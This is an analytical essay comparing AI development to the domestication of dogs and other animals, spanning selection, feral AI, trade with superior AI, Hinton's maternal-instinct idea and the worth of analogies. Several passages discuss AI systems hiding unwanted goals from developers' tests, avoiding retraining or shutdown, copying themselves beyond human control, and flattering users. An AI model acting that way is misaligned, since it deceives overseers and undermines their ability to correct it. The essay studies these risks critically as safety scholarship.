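In a popular version of the argument, written for Human Progress, Boudry says that domestication has limits, which is why dogs still bite and resist going to the vet. He hopes for more from AI and thinks developers should make it so submissive that it never resists when people switch it off. His example is a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that people have bred to want to be eaten, and that recommends cuts of its own body to diners. Developers may have an advantage over dog breeders, who had to start with wolves that already had survival instincts, because AI has never had a wild ancestor.

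But developers also select AI systems for intelligence. Müller and colleagues point out, in another passage Boudry quotes, that farmers select animals for traits such as coat colour or the taste of their milk, which don't affect who is in control. Greater cognitive ability could close "the very gap that enables human control." The NESS (2026), a sceptics' website, observes that humanity has never bred an animal more intelligent than humans. Dogs therefore don't show that breeders can keep control of something more intelligent than themselves.

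Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This shows that a large gain in one ability need not bring any wish to dominate. But a chess program has no information about the people who test it, and an AI system with broader abilities might.

Boudry and Friederich raise this difficulty themselves. They expect developers to build systems with situational awareness, meaning that a system knows what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. Such a system might work out which traits its developers are selecting for. If it had selfish goals, it could foresee that revealing them would lead developers to select against it, and so hide them.

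They reply that a system would hide selfish motives only if it was already selfish, so the objection seems to assume the selfishness it was supposed to explain. They add that, on a properly Darwinian account, deception would have to build up over many generations, each a little more selfish than the last, without the designers responding effectively. They know of no good reason to expect this.

The charge of circularity is right that hiding a motive can't create it, but selection acts on variation that already exists, however it arose. Suppose that, by accident, a few AI systems in a large population have goals their developers would not want, and some of these systems conceal them. Tests will remove the systems that misbehave openly and leave the ones that conceal their goals. Hendrycks makes this argument and compares it to human history. Societies have punished aggression for thousands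 of generations without getting rid of it, partly because aggressive people often restrain themselves when they might get caught.

The hidden motive does not have to be selfish either. Boudry and Friederich call an AI system selfish if its own survival is one of its unconditional goals. According to the instrumental convergence argument, a system that cared only about proving theorems could still have a reason to hide this, so that its developers would not retrain it. Their paper sets that argument aside, and Boudry elsewhere calls it weak and speculative. If he is right, their reply is much stronger, but the paper does not show that he is.

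Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* (2026) also argues that what looks like deception by a language model serves no interest of the model's own, because once the model is in use, nothing about its future copies depends on whether it fools anyone. By contrast, a moth whose wing markings fool predators leaves more offspring, so its genes benefit from the trick. This argument is hard to reconcile with Boudry's case for domestication. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* says that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If so, what happens to a model's successors does depend on whether the company catches the behaviour.

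The reply about circularity therefore defends only the narrow claim that blind natural selection would not be to blame if a deceptive AI system caused a catastrophe. Boudry and Friederich concede that this would be small consolation. The reply does not show that people could recognise a friendly AI system as reliably as breeders recognise a friendly dog. Dogs did not behave well in order to be allowed to breed, so we cannot learn from their history how selection works on an animal that understands what it is being selected for. This could be a critical difference between dogs and AI systems, at least those with situational awareness.

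### When AI escapes its breeders

An animal population goes feral when it escapes human control and starts choosing its own mates again. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich apply the term to AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies varied and competed for computing time and money, natural selection could replace human selection. Boudry and Friederich expect, as Hendrycks does, that such systems would then strive for dominance and resist being switched off.

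AI could also escape human control without undergoing blind selection. The paper suggests that intelligent systems might plan their own successors, and that there is no reason to think this process would be any blinder than human breeding. Even if this is true, it is not reassuring. Dogs became friendly to humans because humans chose which dogs to breed, whereas here the AI would do the choosing and its successors would have whatever traits it preferred.

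Boudry has since said that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He also accepts a warning from Müller and colleagues that an incomplete attempt to wipe out feral AI would leave the versions best at evading it, just as heavy use of antibiotics leaves the bacteria that can resist them.

He still doubts that this would end in disaster. Computer viruses have caused trouble for decades, but defenders have kept up with them well enough to prevent a catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. He expects a similar contest with feral AI, in which people would use domesticated AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. He thinks feral AI could threaten human survival only if it improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond.

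Boudry mentions an exception in a footnote. Humans hunted several species of large animal to extinction in the late Pleistocene, which he attributes to a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and "several large and dumb animals." That is uncomfortably close to the case people worry about with AI. He replies that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI as well as with humans. His optimism therefore depends on the domesticated systems being capable enough to compete and staying loyal.

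The two sides recommend similar precautions and disagree mainly about how close the danger is. According to a release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, Müller and his co-authors want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under "absolute and complete" central human control. Boudry would ban the release of AI agents that copy themselves.

### Dogs that prosper by pleasing people

The economist Tyler Cowen asks in *The canine model of AGI*, a 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, who already manipulates humans with something like superintelligence. His main answers are babies and dogs. Dogs made humans fond of them, and people now buy them toys, clothes and advanced surgery. People killed many of the nastier dogs or kept them away from children, and helped the friendly ones breed. Dogs left more descendants by cooperating than they would have by fighting, even though people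 sterilise many of them.

Cowen suggests that chatbots could take the same path. People will recommend the ones they enjoy and companies will promote them, so the most pleasing chatbots will spread. Users will become attached to them, and eventually businesses may sell things meant to please the chatbots. As an economist, he wonders why so many people start by assuming that humans and AI would gain nothing from trading with each other.

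Cowen, like Boudry and Friederich, describes selection by human choice, but the trait it favours is slightly different. Boudry and Friederich's breeder wants a dog that obeys and does no harm. In Cowen's account, dogs do well because people love them, and he admits that owners spend too much time and money on them. He expects the same with chatbots, which will love their users "a bit too much."

A system that pleases its users may not serve their interests. Suppose someone shows a business plan to two chatbots. One calls it brilliant, and the other explains why it will lose money. The second answer is more useful, but if the first gets the better rating, the chatbot's makers have a reason to build more like it. Hendrycks describes the same problem in training. People who try to reward a system for being right end up rewarding it for saying what they believe is right, which can teach it to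 flatter them and confirm their mistakes.

He illustrates this with a story from Paris in 1908, in which a dog jumped into the Seine to rescue a drowning child and grateful onlookers gave it a steak. The dog kept rescuing children and getting steaks until people realised that it was pushing the children in. The onlookers wanted children to be safe but were rewarding the dog for rescues. They eventually caught the dog doing this, but it would be harder to catch a system that knew more than they did.

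Hendrycks counts charm as a selfish trait because people would object to shutting down a chatbot that was funny and attractive or that imitated a dead relative. Boudry and Friederich reject this way of talking. They write that one could say the genes of cocker spaniels are tricking people into breeding them by producing floppy ears, but the simpler explanation is that people like floppy ears. They are right that the spaniel doesn't need to be scheming. But people can also like things that are bad for them, as Boudry's own comparison with cigarettes shows, so they may keep choosing an AI system that harms them even if it isn't scheming either.

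Cowen's trade also depends on each side still having something the other wants. Dogs rely on people for food and shelter, and a chatbot spreads only while customers approve of it. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems far more capable than humans would gain little from working with them, much as people seldom cooperate with ravens. Cowen's model doesn't distinguish a system that is friendly because it cares about people from one that is friendly because friendliness helps it spread. While customers decide which systems spread, the two might behave identically, but only the first would have a reason to stay friendly once customers lost that power.

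## The argument that a weaker species can live well beside a stronger one

Some writers think that living beside much more capable AI need not go badly for people, even if customers and developers have lost the power to decide which AI systems spread. They reason that dogs have lived beside more capable humans for thousands of years, and many of them live well. In this analogy, humans are the dogs and AI is the owner.

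The idea dates back to at least 1863, when Samuel Butler wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler thought people were building their own successors as rulers of the Earth by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. He expected man to eventually become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man," and thought man would probably be better off domesticated than wild.

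He reasoned that people and machines would depend on each other. People treat their animals kindly, he wrote, and machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. He saw that this dependence might end, since machines might one day reproduce without help and people would be eager to bring that about. The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that our servitude has begun if this is already impossible.

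It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant, since he also claimed that meat-eating had, on the whole, made animals happier. Two years later he wrote to the same newspaper that it was a mistake to "animalise" machines, which were extra limbs for the human body, like an umbrella or a railway train. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li talks about AI in a similar way. At a conference in August 2026, she called it a powerful tool that will do harm if people wield it badly (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). If AI remains a tool, nobody has to wonder how it will treat us, so the comparison with kept dogs is for people who think AI might not remain one.

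### How unequal species settle down together

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez looks beyond dogs to other species in *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He disputes a premise he finds in Carlsmith and others, that a powerful AI system with the wrong goals would probably use its power against people. He accepts that it might, but he thinks species with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other, and he expects the same of humans and AI.

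Brennan-Marquez takes most of his examples from nature. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone because they find rodents more easily near the troop. People avoid jellyfish by swimming away or moving a dive, and they hardly ever think about plankton. He also imagines learned bees in 10,000 BC worrying about the rise of humans. They would be right that humans were dangerous but would overestimate the danger, because humans came to depend on bees for pollination.

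Brennan-Marquez argues that these patterns could still apply to a superintelligence much stronger than any animal, because greater capability makes avoidance and cooperation easier as well as elimination. He says the choice depends on which option takes the least effort. If people invented a weapon that could kill whole schools of jellyfish, the same technology might let a diver kill only the jellyfish in her way, and nobody would bother to kill the rest.

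He is right that being able to destroy something is no reason to do it. But he compares the effort of avoiding a threat with the effort of removing it, and leaves out what the stronger side gives up by leaving the weaker side's territory alone. The stronger side tends to give up more as it becomes more capable. Suppose a family with hand tools can farm two hectares. They lose nothing by leaving the forest beyond to the chimpanzees, because they have no use for it. With a bulldozer and a road to market, they could farm 200 hectares, so leaving the forest alone would now mean giving up 198 hectares of crops, even though their feelings about chimpanzees haven't changed. Jellyfish have been fairly safe from people partly because people cannot farm or build on the open sea.

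Greater capability helps the stronger side find and explain deals, but it also helps that side do without its partner. People need bees because they have no cheaper way to pollinate most crops, and a good pollinating robot would remove much of that need. Brennan-Marquez also relies on the weaker side's power to retaliate, which he thinks is why rival companies and criminal gangs often share a market instead of fighting to the end. The threat of retaliation works between rough equals, but the stronger side has less to fear as the gap in capability widens.

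So capability does not make every outcome easier to the same degree. A weaker species does best when it lives somewhere the stronger one doesn't want, or provides something the stronger one can't get elsewhere. Brennan-Marquez admits that human indifference has devastated many rainforest species, and says that people's fate under an indifferent AI would depend entirely on the AI's goals. He still thinks catastrophe is unlikely because it has been rare among all relations between species, though whether those relations can be counted that way is a separate problem.

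He also has a narrow idea of what counts as a catastrophe. He suggests that an AI system might "farm" people in case they prove useful, and compares this with the life of Bengal cats, a domestic breed that no longer has to search for food. If he is right, people would probably survive and might live comfortably, but they could still be disempowered.

### Trading with something better at everything

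Cooperation requires people to have something to offer, and it is not obvious what they could offer a machine that does everything better. One answer is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at producing everything, as long as they differ in what they give up to produce each thing.

Suppose an AI system and a person both need reports and machine parts.

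| | Reports in an hour | Parts in an hour | What one part costs to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 100 | 1 report |
| Person | 1 | 4 | ¼ of a report |

The AI system is 100 times as fast as the person at writing reports and 25 times as fast at making parts. But in the time it takes to make one part, it could write a whole report, while the person could write only a quarter of a report in the time she takes to make one. Both therefore gain if they exchange each part for more than a quarter of a report but less than a whole one. Suppose they agree on half a report. The person makes four parts in an hour and trades them for two reports, twice as many as she could have written in that time. The AI system would have needed 2.4 minutes to make the four parts, long enough to write four reports. It gives her two of those and keeps the other two.

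That gain is worth only 1.2 minutes of the AI system's time for an hour of the person's. The example also assumes that she stays alive and keeps what she has. She needs land for food, and energy for heat and light. Suppose the same land and energy could run the AI system for an extra three minutes for every hour they now support her. It could write five reports in that time, whereas trading with her gains it only two. Asking for less in return would not protect her, because even if she gave the parts away, the system would gain only four reports an hour.

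Taking her resources could also reduce the AI system's output, since she might resist, or other people or AI systems might punish the theft. Let *r* be what her resources would produce for the AI system, *c* the output it would lose by taking them and *s* its gain from trade, all measured in reports per hour. The AI system gains more by taking them than by trading when *r* − *c* > *s*. Here *r* is 5 and *s* is 2, so trade is better for it only if taking her land would lose it more than three reports an hour. Comparative advantage ensures that *s* can be greater than zero, but doesn't affect *r* or *c*.

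The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that machines might displace human workers as they had displaced farm horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. The animals could still plough as well as before, but roughly a quarter of the country's cropland had been growing their feed, and a farmer with a tractor could earn more by using that land to grow crops for sale. Many farmers stopped breeding replacements and sent unneeded animals to slaughter, some to be made into canned dog food.

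Unlike horses, people can own land. If the AI system respects the person's ownership, she can rent some of her land to it, and may live better on the rent than she did by making parts. People could therefore do well even after their work had lost its value, provided that something protected their property. Courts and police, which people run, do that now. If AI systems were more powerful than people, courts and police could protect people's property only as long as the AI systems cooperated. The argument from trade therefore depends on people keeping the control that the second species argument predicts they will lose.

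We don't trade with ants, and people often cite this to dismiss the idea of trade with AI. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, thinks they misunderstand the reason. Ants could do plenty of useful work that nobody could force them to do, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue into cracks. She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

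Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. We can't tell ants what we want or promise them anything in return, and an ant may not remember a bargain five minutes later. If ants could understand even a simple message, such as that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle.

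Grace's point is a good reply to the slogan about ants, but she concedes that people may eventually have less to offer AI than ants could offer us. Ants can reach places we can't, whereas AI systems might one day do everything people do. She argues that even an unskilled creature can be worth paying to get out of the way. But whether it is worth paying depends on how much trouble it can cause. A householder who could remove the ants for less than the price of the honey would have no reason to pay them, even if they understood the offer.

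Butler grouped the horse with the dog, but mechanization affected them very differently. Dogs have also lost most of their old jobs in hunting, herding and guarding, yet Americans now keep around 90 million of them. The number of horses has partly recovered, to 6 or 7 million, largely because people enjoy riding them. Affection protected both animals after their work had lost most of its value, so one way to keep people safe would be for AI to care about them.

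### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that any capable AI agent would soon acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. So he wanted developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct. He called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

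Hinton had previously compared AI to a tiger cub that is cute now but might want to kill you when it grows up. In his new comparison, people are the infant rather than the ones raising it. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a report of a talk he gave in Tenerife, he changed the comparison because AI is too useful for people to get rid of.

A system clever enough to rewrite its own code could presumably delete the instinct. Hinton replies that it wouldn't want to. A mother may long to sleep when her baby cries, but she would not choose to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. A system that really cares about people does have a reason to keep caring, just as a system with any other goal has a reason to protect that goal. But a system that cares about people in slightly the wrong way would also want to keep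 caring in that way, so developers would have to get its caring right before it became powerful enough to resist them.

It is also doubtful that babies control their mothers. A baby's cry can get its mother out of bed, but she decides where it lives and whether it sees a doctor. The baby can influence her because she already wants what is good for it. Babies also grow up and run their own lives, while the humans in Hinton's analogy would remain dependent. One of his slides, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, described AI mothers who would want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential."

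Yann LeCun had offered a different example of the less intelligent directing the more intelligent, in a post that Futurism quoted. He wrote that politicians, business leaders and generals often have staff who are smarter than they are, so he saw no reason to feel threatened by leading smarter machines. This counts against Hinton's claim that mothers are the only model. But a general's staff are not vastly smarter than the general, and they have salaries and careers to lose if they disobey.

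LeCun replied to the maternal proposal by calling it a simplified version of his own. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he wants to build AI systems that can act only to achieve the goals people give them, within fixed guardrails. The two main guardrails would be empathy and subservience to humans, alongside many simpler ones, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Hinton proposed a mother because he thinks keeping AI subservient will fail, so the two men disagree more than LeCun's reply suggests.

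In the same reply, LeCun said that evolution gave humans and many other animals a drive to care for their young, and that as a side effect they also protect and befriend helpless or cute creatures of other species, even some they might otherwise eat. If he is right, dogs owe some of their comfort to an instinct that evolved for the care of babies. An AI system has no evolved parental instinct that could extend to people, so developers would have to create its concern for people directly. The human instinct is also selective. In Tenerife, Hinton pointed out that people think they are more intelligent than chickens and therefore don't consider chickens worthy of rights.

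Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that the maternal instinct has weak scientific support. Many mothers don't bond with their babies immediately, and attachment often develops over time. Hinton has acknowledged that mothers also face social pressure to look after their children. The objection weakens his wording more than his proposal, which requires that some parents reliably care, whatever the cause. If care is partly learned, that may even help his proposal, because developers train AI systems rather than breed them. But nobody could count on social pressure to have the same effect on a superintelligence.

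Few people have tried to build AI based on Hinton's mother-child proposal. When an interviewer asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a later attempt in a tiny simulated world, based on the theory that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In this world, people get thirsty and ask for water, and the child network either serves them within two steps or does its own task for a reward. If the water is poisoned, the network has to replace it before serving it. A mother network judges the child network's proposed actions and blocks the harmful ones, and the child network learns to reproduce those judgements so that it can manage once the mother network is removed.

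The child scores each action by how well it can guarantee that harm to others stays low from then on. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, doing the child's own task first harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to help safely, so it scores 0.2 out of 1. Replacing the water scores 1. The child may not take any action that scores below 0.5 if a better one exists. Balogh shows that this veto holds however large the child's own reward becomes. If the score only multiplied the child's own reward, a large enough reward would outweigh it. In 486 test episodes without the mother, the networks caused no avoidable harm.

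The veto held because Balogh prevented the child from changing it. Hinton hopes that a system able to remove its own concern for people would choose not to, though he has called his proposal "the best I can do here, so far." Balogh says he has no general result about whether a system would make that choice, and he did not test a child more capable than its mother. So the experiment supports the modest claim that a learned concern for others can survive further training when something protects it.

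### What dogs have received

Whether it would be good for AI to treat people as people treat dogs depends on how people treat dogs. Dogs have done extremely well in numbers. Common estimates put their population at 700 million to a billion, compared with 200,000 to 250,000 wolves, or at least 2,800 dogs for every wolf. But wolves are so scarce mostly because people shot, trapped and poisoned them across much of Europe and North America. The comparison shows that dogs benefited from siding with the stronger species, but also that the stronger species had made living apart from it very dangerous.

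Roughly three-quarters of the world's dogs roam free, some with owners who let them out and many with none. They live largely on scraps and rubbish, and die of disease, hunger and traffic. Researchers who followed 364 puppies of street dogs in West Bengal, India, found that only about a fifth survived to breeding age and that people contributed to most of the deaths. People in the same neighbourhoods also helped keep street dogs alive by feeding them.

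Pets live much better, but people set the terms and the animals have no say in them. In the United States, owners have had about four-fifths of their dogs sterilised, usually to prevent unwanted litters. Norwegian law allows the operation only when there is a good reason for it, so most dogs there remain intact. American shelters still kill more than 300,000 dogs a year, some because they are sick or dangerous and others because nobody will take them. That is far fewer than in the 1970s, thanks to sterilisation and adoption. Vets also put dogs down to spare them a painful death, a kindness most countries do not allow people to choose for themselves.

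Breeding for looks has given some dogs lifelong health problems. Many bulldogs and pugs struggle to breathe and overheat easily because their faces are so flat. In a British survey of pedigree dogs, more than 80 percent of bulldog litters were delivered by caesarean section, largely because the puppies' heads are big for their mothers' hips. Many Cavalier King Charles spaniels have skulls too small for their brains, which can cause severe pain. The people who bred these dogs cared about them, but they selected for a kind of face they loved, and the dogs suffered as a result. A superintelligence that was fond of people might likewise favour the traits it liked in us even when they were bad for us.

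Dogs therefore fare differently on numbers, welfare and control. There are a great many of them, but their welfare ranges from excellent to terrible, depending on where they are born and who owns them. They have almost no control over their collective future, and pets have little control over their own lives. Success on one measure does not bring success on the others. Chickens outnumber dogs many times over, but most of those raised for meat live only a few weeks, in crowded sheds. A wild wolf chooses its own mate and hunting ground, but it can't influence the government that decides whether people may shoot it.

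### Would a comfortable kept life be a catastrophe?

In the best version of this arrangement, AI would keep everyone healthy, safe and entertained, and would make all the important decisions. Some people would not call this a catastrophe, because they care most about how well people's lives go. Billions of people now live with hunger, illness or violence that a benevolent superintelligence might end. Most people in history have lived under rulers they didn't choose, and many still had lives worth living. Brennan-Marquez finds it odd to call domestication a catastrophe for Bengal cats, and can easily imagine people flourishing more under such an arrangement than they ever have on their own.

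Others would call it one of the worst things that could happen. Toby Ord counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survives. If people later came to hate the arrangement, they could not leave it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the person could not prevent it. A pet dog is in that position even with a devoted owner, who may fall ill, move house or lose interest. Some who favour halting AI development think a life like the dog's is the best outcome they can realistically hope for, and that it isn't worth the risk.

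Part of this disagreement is about risk. If the AI's goodwill were guaranteed forever, someone who worries only that it might end should accept the arrangement, but someone who thinks people ought to govern themselves would still refuse, however pleasant it was. Nobody knows how to give such a guarantee, so both have reason to be wary.

The comparison with dogs also makes the arrangement look better than it should, because people have bred dogs for generations to be content with human company. A wolf caught in the wild would hate living in a flat, and people today are more like the wolf, at least in wanting a say in how they live. An AI in the owner's position could give people a say, or change them until they no longer wanted one. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, most of humanity is dead, and the AI systems keep engineered creatures that are to humans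 what corgis are to wolves. These creatures sit in offices all day, happily approving of everything the AI systems do.

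## The argument against reasoning from animals at all

Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, objects in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024) that people can pick whichever analogy suits their view of advanced AI, such as chimpanzees if they fear it or dogs if they don't. He thinks people should largely stop using analogies as arguments about AI, whether with animals, aliens or nuclear weapons, and should argue from evidence and detailed models instead.

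### A chimpanzee or a golden retriever

Barnett's main example comes from an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra accidentally teaching AI to deceive us*. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked Cotra which analogies she found useful. Cotra, who then studied AI risk for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, passed on one from an art podcast comparing training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming and its keepers may do everything right, but as an adult it "could just tear off your face."

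Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have served as well, and he suspects that a retriever would have undermined her case. He accepts that the chimpanzee illustrates the logical possibility that an AI system could seem friendly during training and turn out otherwise. But he doesn't think the example makes this outcome plausible, or gives any reason to prefer the alarming image to the reassuring one.

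Optimists also choose their animals selectively. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a sceptic who expects AI to serve people as dogs do. One reader told Barnett that the golden retriever was the more selective choice, since humans have domesticated only a tiny minority of species.

According to Barnett, people use analogies for three purposes: to explain an unfamiliar idea, as when a teacher compares electric current to water in a pipe; to illustrate how they picture something; and to work out how often something happens, by offering a case as a member of a reference class. He thinks only the third use gives any evidence, and that the evidence stays weak until somebody has searched for all the relevant cases without favouring those that evoke the desired image.

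This list leaves out the kind of analogy that Hesse and Bartha defend, which rests on a shared cause and doesn't require counting. Cotra gave a reason of this kind when she said that developers don't write an AI system's behaviour line by line, as programmers did with Google Maps. They run "a black box search procedure," which she found "much more like breeding or raising" an animal. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software, but it doesn't favour comparing AI to chimpanzees. People have bred retrievers for their temperament for many generations, and nobody has done so with chimpanzees. Barnett made this point in reply to a reader, arguing that developers select AI systems for good behaviour rather than taking them from the wild. He and Cotra were then disagreeing about how people make AI systems, which is more useful to argue about than which animal comes to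 mind.

### Forecasting without analogies

In place of the usual pictures, Barnett expects AI systems to be "born directly into our society" and fluent in human languages because they learned from human writing. They would work with people, befriend hundreds of millions of them, and improve gradually while companies inspected and selected the systems. He calls this a simple extension of present trends.

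Several readers replied that Barnett's passage was an analogy in disguise. One said the wording reassures people partly by making them think of children, who seldom set out to destroy the community they grow up in. Another argued that calling a forecast "straightforward" hides the reasoning behind it, whereas opponents can at least see what to attack in an analogy. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as a deliberately evocative picture and had not offered it as an argument.

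That is a fair defence of the passage, but a forecast based on today's AI systems also moves from a familiar case to an unfamiliar one, because nobody can observe a superintelligence. Today's systems are a closer match to a superintelligence than any animal is in how people make them, though they may be a poor match in what they could do if people tried to stop them.

A close match can also make people overconfident. Barnett complains that in online discussions of AI risk, comparing AI to domesticated animals meets more resistance than comparing it to aliens would, although nobody has met an alien. One reader defended this by saying that "alien" mostly conveys that we don't know what to expect, whereas a familiar case makes it tempting to assume that particular patterns will continue. Barnett replied that "alien" also suggests a Hollywood invader out to exterminate us.

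Another reader suggested offering analogies in opposed pairs and then saying where AI falls between them. This works well with Cotra's chimpanzee and Barnett's retriever. The obvious difference is that people have shaped one by breeding, which raises the question of whether training does to AI what breeding did to dogs. But the speaker still chooses both animals, and pairing a chimpanzee with a tiger would not help.

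A more modest proposal is to rank analogies below models and reference classes but still give them some weight. On this view, it is fair to answer an analogy with a counter-analogy, as long as both sides examine how well each one fits. Barnett could accept most of this, since he grants that analogies have their uses and mainly objects when an argument depends on them. The reader who proposed the ranking added that no sharp line separates an analogy from a reference class. The harder it is for an opponent to find an equally natural reference class that supports the opposite conclusion, the better the original one is.

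Cotra's example is also aimed at people who compare AI systems to children and expect them to turn out well if developers treat them well and set a good example. The chimpanzee is a good counterexample to the claim that this must work. Barnett agrees that appearances can be misleading, but he asks for evidence that they are misleading in the case of AI, which an example about a chimpanzee can't provide.

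### Whether the choice of comparison changes minds

Barnett fears that analogies give people detailed but false mental pictures. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…* (2023), a review published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The review groups them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has.

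One analogy for how people relate to AI is "animal", which suggests a creature that can act for itself but lacks the full competence of a human. Lawyers have used it to ask whether robots should have some protection from abuse, and who is liable when one does damage. The same comparison can therefore lead a judge to think about dog bites and a reader of Stuart Russell to think about gorillas losing their forests. Maas warns that putting one analogy forward hides the alternatives, and that it can lead people to credit a technology with features it doesn't have. He doesn't want people to give up analogies, though, and thinks doing so may be impossible.

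In the best-known experiment he cites, from 2011, psychologists described crime in a city as a beast to some people and as a virus to others, then asked what the city should do. Those who read about a beast were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement, while the others put more weight on measures resembling public health. But most people in both groups still preferred law enforcement.

The evidence about AI is mixed. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues report an experiment within a nationally representative online survey. People who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than those who read about it as a "Pandora's box." Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference on their own, but they did change the effect of the text.

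Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested subtler wording. They asked 815 people in the United States for their views on AI before and after reading several pages about it. In the four main groups, 718 people read about either language models or recommendation systems, described in either human or neutral terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think," and the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The human terms made little or no difference to people's views about losing control of AI, or about anything else the researchers asked. The other 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views shifted substantially. One of those articles compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons, but it also argued openly that AI was dangerous, so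 the experiment can't show what the comparison contributed.

The closest thing to a test of the ape argument is an informal poll that Katja Grace describes in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024). She and Nathan Young asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, then asked again after each person had read one of eleven arguments. One was the second species argument, which *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* illustrates with a picture of an orangutan and the question of whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans.

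In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percent. The second species argument did moderately well, but arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control did better. Grace and Young also included a dummy argument that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. The ranking doesn't mean much, since Grace calls the poll "scrappy" and, if the groups were about equal, only about 45 people saw each argument.

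In an early round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change theirs. Grace thinks the counterarguments explain the difference. If she is right, whether the audience hears counterarguments matters more than which animal a speaker picks.

None of these studies gave some people the chimpanzee analogy and others the retriever analogy, so they don't show how much Cotra's choice would have mattered. *From tools to thieves* (2025) instead collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans. Some metaphors predicted how far people trusted AI and were willing to adopt it, but people who already distrust AI may simply choose darker metaphors.

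### Counting how species have fared

The search Barnett asks for is possible, at least roughly, for comparisons that put humans in the animals' position. It would look at how other species have fared beside a more capable one. An outcome could count as bad if a population is extinct or the IUCN puts it in one of its three threatened categories (Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered).

All seven living species of great ape besides humans are threatened with extinction, so each counts as a bad outcome. The IUCN lists the chimpanzee and the bonobo as Endangered, and both gorilla species and all three orangutan species as Critically Endangered.

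Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) lists 14 large domesticated mammals, counting only plant-eaters that weigh more than about 45 kilograms. None of the 14 is in danger of dying out. They are the cow, sheep, goat, pig, horse, donkey, two camels, llama (counted together with the alpaca), reindeer, water buffalo, yak, Bali cattle and gayal.

Their wild ancestors have done much worse. The last known aurochs, the ancestor of most cattle, died in Poland in 1627, while there are now about 1.5 billion cattle. The wild ancestors of domestic horses and wild dromedaries are also extinct. The wild forms or nearest wild relatives of seven others are threatened: the donkey, the Bactrian camel, the reindeer, the water buffalo, the yak, Bali cattle and the gayal. Only the wild relatives of the pig, llama, sheep and goat are not classed as threatened. Przewalski's horse, a relative of the domestic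 horse, survives but is endangered. Counting it as the wild form would move the horse from extinct to threatened, but the total in those two groups would still be ten.

The IUCN reported in October 2025 that it had assessed 172,620 species and found 48,646 of them threatened. It lists roughly 900 more as having died out since 1500.

| Reference class | Number counted | Extinct | Threatened | Bad outcomes |
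|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes other than humans | 7 | 0 | 7 | 100% |
| Large domesticated mammals | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Their wild ancestors or nearest wild relatives | 14 | 3 | 7 | 71% |
| Domesticated and wild forms together | 28 | 3 | 7 | 36% |
| All species the IUCN has assessed | 172,620 | about 900 | 48,646 | about 29% |

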